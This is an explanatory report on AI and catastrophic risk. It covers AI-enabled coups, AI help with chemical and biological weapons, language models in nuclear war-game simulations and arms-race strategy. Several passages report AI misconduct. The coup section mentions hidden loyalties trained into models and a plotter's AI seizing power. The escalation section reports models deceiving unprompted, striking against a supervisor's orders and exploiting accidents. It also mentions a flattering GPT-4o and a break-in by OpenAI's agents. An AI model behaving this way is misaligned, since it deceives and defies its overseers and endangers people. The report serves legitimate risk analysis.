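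"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, so researchers can test only parts of it on today's systems.

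For now, AI reduces the number of people a government needs to watch a population much more than the number it needs to control that population by force. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, and even more informants, for 16 million people. Software could now do much of their reading and filing. But a government would still need people to make arrests, guard prisons and confront crowds. Robots can't yet replace them, just as they haven't replaced infantry in Ukraine.

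Another reader objection to *AI-enabled coups*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, is that a plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI, with few people left to keep it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, it could take power instead. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and leave everyone else worse off.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. The Takaichi case shows the weakness of relying on refusals alone, since the user seems to have switched to other tools. Shared access would do more to stop a plotter, because an army or parliament with equally capable systems could resist. A ruler would still depend on the engineers who run the data centres. They are far fewer than soldiers,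 so they would be easier to bribe or threaten, but even a small group could shut down the systems he relied on.

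## Can AI made for medicine and biology be turned to weapons?

Drug companies use AI to propose molecules that might treat a disease and reject those likely to poison the patient. Biologists use language models to plan experiments and work out why they failed. A weapons programme needs much of the same knowledge. There is good evidence that AI can supply some of it, but much less evidence that AI has helped anyone use it to build a working weapon.

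### A drug model that looked for poisons

In the clearest published case, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, took a program that normally penalises toxic molecules and made it reward them instead, as King’s College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts. They had never thought about how their technology could be misused until the organisers of an arms control meeting in Switzerland asked the company to talk about it. The program proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons* (2022) reports that this took under six hours.

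Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022 and later briefed the White House science office. A company had built the model to help develop medicines, and a small change of goal was enough to make it design poisons instead. The list included a nerve agent that governments already knew to be deadly, which suggests that at least some of the predictions were roughly right.

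But the researchers made none of the 40,000 molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as the program predicted, or whether a chemist could make them at all. A weapon also has to be produced in sufficient quantity, survive storage and reach its victims, and most candidates would probably fail at one of these stages. Governments have known of lethal chemicals for more than a century, so a shortage of ideas was never the main obstacle for weapons programmes.

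In 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning these weapons, asked a group of scientists to study the problem. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the traditional obstacles as hands-on experience, access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains, and finds that AI now lowers the technical barriers to planning. Planning software does not supply ingredients or equipment, though it may replace some of the hands-on experience.

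Urbina and colleagues proposed several precautions, including a hotline for reporting suspicious work and controlled online access to models instead of free downloads. Controlled access could stop an outsider who wants to use a company's model, but it would do little about a government that trains its own. They give "an adversarial state" as an example of who might cause harm.

### A trial with 153 beginners

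The Urbina study was purely computational. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help people with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

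The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The difference is not significant, but there were too few successes to rule out a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

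The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners could complete a task without AI, about 28 could do it with AI, but the true number might be anywhere from 15 to 52. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, so AI probably helped somewhat.

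The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, which beginners may not know enough to recognise. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

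The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a real plotter. But the trial may also understate the danger, because developers have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an interest in a reassuring answer, helped fund the trial, but the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

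### Where developers draw the line

AI companies test each new model for dangerous knowledge before releasing it, and Anthropic publishes its results in documents called system cards. Anthropic uses two thresholds. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use existing chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between helping a beginner with a known threat and helping an expert create a new one.

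Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the first threshold but not the second. The system card reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, applies this judgement to Claude Mythos 5 but calls it "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to its transparency page, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5.

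These judgements seem to conflict with the results of the Hong trial, since a model at CB-1 should help beginners a great deal. Part of the explanation is that the trial used older models, from mid-2025. Companies also use the thresholds to decide when to take precautions. A company may treat a model as dangerous because it is no longer confident enough to release it without extra protection, even if it hasn't shown that a beginner could build a weapon with it. In June, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

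The second threshold is hard to interpret because its wording has changed. It used to refer to helping expert teams that had moderate resources. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a website that tracks changes in companies' policies, records that a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Under the new wording, a model could save a team of weapons scientists years of work and still fall below the threshold because it couldn't replace the team's best members. That would explain how Mythos 5 can offer significant help to well-resourced attackers and still fall short of CB-2.

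Outsiders have few ways to check this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's finding that a later model also falls short of CB-2, and notes that the company depends on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests can be more realistic than automated ones, but they are slow to repeat, and Anthropic releases a new model every month or two.

### Why a state laboratory is a different case

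Neither the trial nor the system cards measure what a government's weapons scientists would gain. The people in the trial had to learn basic skills from scratch. A state laboratory employs people who mastered those skills years ago, and it can buy equipment, make things and test them. It can also train a model on secret results from its own past work, without the safeguards that American companies add. A specialist who gets a wrong answer may see the mistake at once and ask a better question, while a beginner may waste a week on it. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped their participants.

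Anthropic once had a threshold that referred directly to governments. The part quoted in the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) concerned whether a model could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. That is closer to the right question, but a company would struggle to answer it because it doesn't know how good those programmes are and can't run an experiment inside one.

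Researchers could get closer to an answer by repeating the Hong trial with experienced scientists. Teams would work for several months on a difficult but harmless problem. Half the teams would use the best available models, and independent judges would compare the teams' progress. The trial would show whether AI saves experts a few days or most of a year, though it would leave out any unpublished knowledge that scientists in a secret programme have.

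### Who gains more

For now, the evidence suggests that states with existing programmes gain more from AI than small groups without them. AI mainly offers knowledge and faster planning, but a weapon also requires a laboratory, materials and people with practical experience, which these states already have and small groups lack. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and several trained scientists, but it failed to produce a working biological weapon. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

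A state may also value secrecy more than speed. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme, and the West learned much of what it knew from defectors. If AI let a government run such a programme with a tenth of the staff, fewer people could notice, object or defect. Rulers could gain the same advantage from automating their police, though both possibilities are equally speculative at present.

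But the danger also depends on who gains. Most governments that could build these weapons have chosen not to, because they fear retaliation or see little military use for them. A group that wants mass death may not be held back by either concern, so a small increase in its chances of success could be worse than a large increase in a state's ability. There are also far more potential groups than states, which is why the political scientist James Fearon considers wider access to such weapons the main danger.

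Automated laboratories could narrow the gap between states and small groups. The OPCW's scientists describe companies that run experiments for customers over the internet, so the customer never touches a chemical, and cite a count of 15 such organisations. As they spread, a lack of laboratory experience could become less of an obstacle. But these companies can also check who their customers are and refuse suspicious orders. The OPCW report recommends such checks, along with filters in chemistry software that block attempts to design banned substances.

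### What two treaties already forbid

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It had 188 parties in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for a forbidden purpose. It has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

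Both treaties therefore ban substances according to their intended use, whether or not AI helped to design them. The chemical convention also lists chemicals, and these lists determine much of what states must declare and inspectors must check, but the ban is wider than the lists. A government that made one of Urbina's 40,000 molecules as a weapon would break the convention even if nobody had listed or named that molecule. A company that generates such molecules on a computer to study the danger is in a different position, because it has no weapon and no hostile purpose.

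Only the chemical convention has inspectors. States declare relevant chemicals and factories to the OPCW, whose staff inspect them. A party can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, though no party did so in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW's director-general told member states in October 2025 that its staff cannot open an investigation themselves (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The organisation also has no mandate to regulate misuse of AI. Its scientists want it to hire AI specialists, keep track of companies that sell chemical-design software, and agree with governments on signs of misuse.

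AI could make inspection harder by moving some of the work of developing weapons onto computers. Inspectors and customs officers look for purchases of chemicals and equipment, but the scientists warn that these may reveal only part of the activity if a customer designs something remotely and another company makes it. Inspectors can use AI too. The report recommends software that flags inconsistencies in states' declarations, with a person checking the results, and suggests using design models to identify dangerous chemicals before anyone makes them.

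Even inspectors can't stop a state that is willing to accept the consequences. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accuses Russia of repeated poisonings and of systematically using riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons. None of the alleged attacks required AI, and the dispute over them has been about evidence and punishment.

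The biological convention has no comparable organisation. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, joined it and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) notes that President Trump promised in September 2025 that the United States would lead in enforcing the convention. He spoke of an AI system for verification. Such a system might compare scientific publications, trade records and satellite images, but verification would still require inspectors with the right to enter suspicious buildings.

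A working group has put verification back on the agenda since 2022. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's August session, delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 percent of a draft report. The text on verification mostly settles what future discussions may cover, so an inspectorate would be years away even if delegates adopted the text. The group had five working days left, in December 2026, before its mandate expired. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, told delegates that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

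## Does AI make escalation or nuclear war more likely?

A new chemical or biological weapon takes months or years to develop, but nine states already have nuclear weapons, and a crisis between two of them could turn into war within hours. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. AI could contribute in three ways: a leader could take bad advice from a model, automated systems could attack each other faster than people can intervene, or a state could fear that a rival will find and destroy its nuclear forces. Researchers have studied models' choices in thousands of simulated crises. The concern about machine speed still rests mostly on reasoning, and strategists disagree about whether AI will ever threaten well-hidden nuclear weapons.

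### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential experiment. Eight copies of the same language model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The experiment tested five models in a total of 150 simulations. For each model, ten simulations started in peace, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack.

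All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. But most of the increases between the beginning and the end were too small to be statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear actions made up at most 0.21 percent of the total, but the eight countries took hundreds of actions per simulation, so GPT-3.5 still averaged about one nuclear action each time. Nuclear actions made up about 7 percent of the total for GPT-4-Base, a version without training to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its explanation for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The simulations had no human players, though Rivera and colleagues cite other war games in which human players tended to be more cautious.

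These models are now long out of date. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in 14,400 simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that models in these simulations behaved deceptively without being told to and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results are evidence that it can happen but not of how often it would in a real headquarters.

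The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they would do, and could bluff. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only that side was told.

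In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

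Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the accident rule raised to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, as opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

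A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy from eight models. About half of the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. In these crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Recommendations to threaten nuclear use were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

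The two results differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The two sides in Payne's games made about 31 choices per game in total. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest of the gap could come from the deadlines, the different models, or opponents that hit back. A long crisis may also change how a model behaves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and scored the civilian harm expected from the targets they picked. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, a change that single-question tests would miss.

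### Why the games may mislead

Some of the models' aggression came from their instructions. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Gemini was therefore partly following instructions when it played this leader as a madman. In the benchmark, changing only the country made a large difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may be reasonable, since real states have different nuclear doctrines, but it makes any single rate of "AI escalation" hard to interpret.

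The way these studies score actions also affects their results. Rivera and colleagues gave a peaceful act –2 points, a show of force 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A country that made one peaceful act for every show of force would therefore get a positive score and appear to be escalating. In Payne's games, a model could win outright with a nuclear attack, though a real leader who won that way might lose several cities. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models, but won 75 percent of its games with deadlines, in which it escalated much further.

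The models also faced no real danger. Payne suggests that human restraint may depend partly on fear, which was intense during the Cuban Missile Crisis. People in a war game don't face real danger either, so a fair comparison would put people and models through the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. The closest comparison is a simulated crisis between the United States and China by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models tended to be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Researchers could settle much of this by having officers and diplomats play Payne's game under the same instructions. If the officers and diplomats also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the rules would be a better explanation for the nuclear use than anything particular to the models.

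Armed forces are buying models to advise people rather than replace them. Drinkall lists American contracts for such models, including Thunderforge, a project to draft and test military plans for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI is helping to build Thunderforge and also co-wrote the nuclear benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the benchmark's results. An advisory model could make a nuclear threat seem routine by listing it as an option beside sanctions and troop movements.

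A model may also give different advice when asked again. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An adviser who wanted to threaten nuclear use could keep asking until the model recommended it, then show the president only that answer. More careful staff could ask many times and treat disagreement as a warning. But consistent advice isn't necessarily safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

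None of these experiments tested whether leaders make worse decisions with a model's advice than without it. Testing that would require giving some human teams a model's advice and others only human advice.

### When two machines answer each other

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook about flies was on sale on Amazon for millions of dollars. Two booksellers were using software to set their prices. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first one's. Neither rule was absurd on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent every round, until it passed $23 million.

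Automated weapons could form the same kind of loop if each side's response triggers a stronger one from the other. Suppose two navies patrol a narrow strait, and each has given its weapons rules that look purely defensive.

| Time | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | Country A's drone loses its navigation signal and drifts over the border | None, because this is a fault |
| 02:14:04 | Country B's air defence locks its radar onto the drone | Track anything that crosses the border |
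| 02:14:05 | A's electronic warfare system jams the radar | Jam any radar that locks onto our aircraft |
| 02:14:09 | B's battery shoots down the drone and two others nearby | Treat jamming as the start of an attack |
| 02:14:30 | A's coastal battery fires a missile at B's battery | Return fire before the launcher can move |
| 02:16:10 | The missile kills eleven of B's soldiers | |
| 02:17:00 | Officers on both sides finish reading the first alert | |

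A military lawyer might have approved each rule separately, but neither country could test how the rules would interact, because each kept its own secret. By the time A's government explains that a drone had a navigation fault, eleven of B's soldiers are dead and B's government has little reason to believe the explanation. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of Payne's games, and there too opponents could not distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack. Some models that had escalated by accident then tried to exploit the false impression that they had done so deliberately.

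If A's rules had required a person to approve any attack on a crewed target, the sequence would have stopped after the loss of three drones. But under that rule, A could lose its battery if B really were attacking. Both sides therefore have a reason to make an exception for self-defence, which is the kind of rule that kept this loop going.

Fujimoto and Benz list speed among the features of military AI that could create new paths to escalation, but no publicly known clash has escalated in this way. Weapons that select their own targets are still rare, even in Ukraine, so there are few places where automated systems on both sides can fire on each other without human involvement. The lack of past cases will become less reassuring as armies deploy more of these weapons.

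### AI in nuclear command

A fast conventional clash wouldn't by itself cause a nuclear launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Governments publish far less about the software that shapes what those people see.

The best public evidence comes from the United States. Its 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to sort and analyse the data. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. That would bring AI closer to nuclear decisions, but it doesn't show that a model assesses whether a nuclear attack is under way. General Anthony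 Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help his staff handle information faster, but that a person must always make the decision.

Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. A small crew still had to take part, and the system needed no machine learning.

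A promise of human control covers the decision to launch but not necessarily the warning that prompts it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. A modern system might have recognised the reflection, but it might also have merged the report with other data and reported an attack with 97 percent confidence. That figure would deserve little trust, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack and developers would have to train and test the system on simulations.

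### How hidden weapons could become visible

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by hiding some weapons on submarines and trucks that move around. An attacker that can't find them all must expect to lose some of its own cities.

An attacker could use image recognition to look for missile trucks in satellite pictures, and other AI models to pick out the faint sound of a submarine from underwater sensors. More frequent pictures would make trucks much easier to find. A truck that travels at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres an hour after a satellite last saw it. If a satellite sees it every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 55 square kilometres. Roads narrow it further. But a missile from another continent takes about half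 an hour to arrive, during which the truck could move 25 kilometres. The attacker would therefore have to keep tracking the truck and redirect the missile in flight, or fire from much closer.

Better tracking of nuclear launchers can be dangerous even if it can't find them all. A state that thinks a rival could destroy most of its launchers may build more and spread them out. It may also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or let officers in the field fire without new orders. These steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make it more likely that a false alarm or a mistake by a junior officer will start a war. In a crisis, each side may consider striking first because it thinks the other is about to.

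### Fearon's case against a disarming strike

James Fearon doubts that AI will undo mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. He argues that to escape retaliation, a state would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroys practically all of the enemy's nuclear forces. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to a system far beyond human ability.

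His main objection to such a strike is that nobody could test it. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together almost perfectly on the first attempt. A simulation could estimate the chance of success, but leaders could not know whether to trust the estimate.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, though, because the same tracking software would guide every attack. If the software had no serious flaw, the strike might do better than this calculation suggests, but a single decoy design that fooled the software could save dozens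 of launchers.

The defender also has many cheap countermeasures. It can deploy decoys, choose patrol routes at random so that no computer can predict them, keep its command systems off outside networks, and use printed codes. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's argument that enough deception by the defender may make it impossible for any computer to combine all the necessary sensor data. Fearon suggests in a footnote that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively.

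Better missile defences would have limits too, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could even smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities and leave them there. This would preserve deterrence, but few people would consider it safer.

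Fearon concludes that economic and conventional military superiority won't let a state with AGI safely invade a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 percent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. AI could make one side stronger without making it care more about what is at stake.

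Fearon is more worried that AI will give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction and better tools for turning societies against themselves. If AI let anyone make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he expects that more than one person would try. This argument is plausible, but so far neither the trial by Hong and colleagues nor the record of AI influence campaigns supports it much. His argument about disarming strikes is stronger because it relies on limits that would apply even to much better AI.

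### Fear without a disarming strike

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see more danger of nuclear instability. They define AGI as a system at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. For much of their argument, they accept the claim that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control over every other state. A government that believed this would have a reason to attack before its rival finished building AGI, especially if the rival could not credibly promise not to use it for domination. Racing makes this worse because states that prioritize speed have less time to be cautious and to adapt to each new advance.

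Later in the paper, they question whether AGI would provide such an advantage, so they partly agree with Fearon. They also agree with him that states shouldn't race. The main difference is that he asks what AGI could do to a well-protected nuclear force, while they ask what a government might do if it expected the worst. It could start a war because it feared a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, share this concern.

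Fearon partly accepts this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more realistic danger, so he recommends making second-strike forces more robust. His technical argument is convincing, but it should reassure potential victims more in the long run than during a crisis. An attacker would need to be almost certain that its strike would work, but even a small chance that it would might lead a frightened defender to take dangerous precautions. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike possible.

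Much depends on how quickly the defender can respond. It can deploy decoys or change patrol routes fairly quickly, but a new class of missile submarine usually takes more than a decade to design and build. A rival that already had the sensors could install a better tracking model in weeks.

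## Why might the years before AGI be especially dangerous?

A government that fears for its nuclear forces may take dangerous steps even if no attacker could destroy them. Several strategists extend this reasoning to the whole pre-AGI period, when states expect a powerful technology but don't know who will get it first or what it will do. The fullest exchange on the subject is the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Its contributors disagree about what makes these years dangerous, and so about whether states should hurry through them.

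### Not knowing how far a rival has got

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, starts from what Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself can look as if it is preparing to attack. Neighbours that can't tell the difference assume the worst and arm too, and each side may come to fear that it will face a stronger enemy later. Kreps blames this uncertainty about intentions for the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, including those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

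She thinks AI makes the dilemma worse. Progress in AI is harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites can count, because it takes place in data, code and private computer clusters. Companies also lead much of the work, so a rival government may mistake a firm's commercial decision for national policy. In her view, uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation, and the most dangerous period is the "ambiguous interim" before AGI.

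Kreps therefore recommends a faster and more visible path to AGI, which she defines as a system that reasons, learns and plans by itself across many fields. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that transparency is moderate, meaning that governments and competing firms can see test results and roughly how much computing power each developer uses, but not its code or training data. She expects AGI to help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies would build their own simulators but agree on common ways to test them, so that rivals could at least start from similar forecasts.

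Kreps's argument depends heavily on her time frame. If AGI is 25 years away, cutting the wait to 15 removes a decade of guessing. If it is three years away, there is little waiting to cut and hardly any time to build trust. Speed and visibility may also conflict, because a state that expects to win a race has good reason to hide its progress. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed could lose out, and that China might prefer secrecy. She suggests starting with small steps that others can check, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and recording energy use.

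The events of 2026 support only part of her argument. American companies publish long test reports on new models, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes estimates of how quickly AI's cyber skills are improving, so a foreign government can follow much of this from public sources. But outsiders still can't establish what Claude did inside the Maven targeting system during a closely watched war. A worried rival also wants to know what an army has connected a model to, which test results don't show.

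### Racing and cutting corners

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the danger is the speed of the AI race itself. He avoids the term AGI but predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Developers don't know how to control such systems reliably, and being careful takes time. Brundage expects rivals to test less so they can move faster.

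He gives examples from before mid-2025. Companies had sometimes held a model back for many months, but their later reports described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. RAND's security experts thought the leading firms were years away from keeping out a capable state's spies, so a thief could get the most advanced models and use them less carefully than their makers would.

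Brundage expects armies to face the same pressure, because the disadvantage of being more cautious than an enemy will come to seem intolerable. The crises he foresees include a war that automated systems start before people can intervene, an attack on a rival's AI programme, a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, and a loss of human control over an advanced system.

The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

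They reject this picture because it leaves out the risks that racing creates for the winner. Suppose that whenever either state races, both lose 1.5 on average through accidents or war. A state that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. If the other side races, racing too is still better, at 0.5 against –1.5. Each state would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, so transparency is much more useful than in the original game.

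Brundage expected AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025, and the test results and official warnings of 2026 suggest that he was roughly right but somewhat early. He also expected biological attacks to become dramatically easier by then, but the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this among beginners. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 supports his worry about keeping AI under control. The pause in training that followed shows that a company can slow down after a scare, but it may not keep doing so if its competitors carry on.

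### Why a declining state might attack first

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, asks when a race would lead one state to attack another. He thinks the most relevant route is preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack is a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. Mueller notes that pre-emptive attacks may be legal, but preventive ones usually aren't. Brundage uses "preemptive war" for both.

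Political scientists usually analyse the preventive motive as a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers was that a rising state can't commit to staying generous once it is strong. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that when shifts in power are large and rapid, this problem can rule out any peaceful bargain.

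In a two-period version of this argument, a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, dispute something worth 1 in the present and W in the future. D would win a war with probability p1 now, but only p2 once R has AGI. The winner keeps everything from then on. War costs D cD and costs R cR.

If D attacks now, it wins the present and the future with probability p1, so it can expect:

p1(1 + W) – cD

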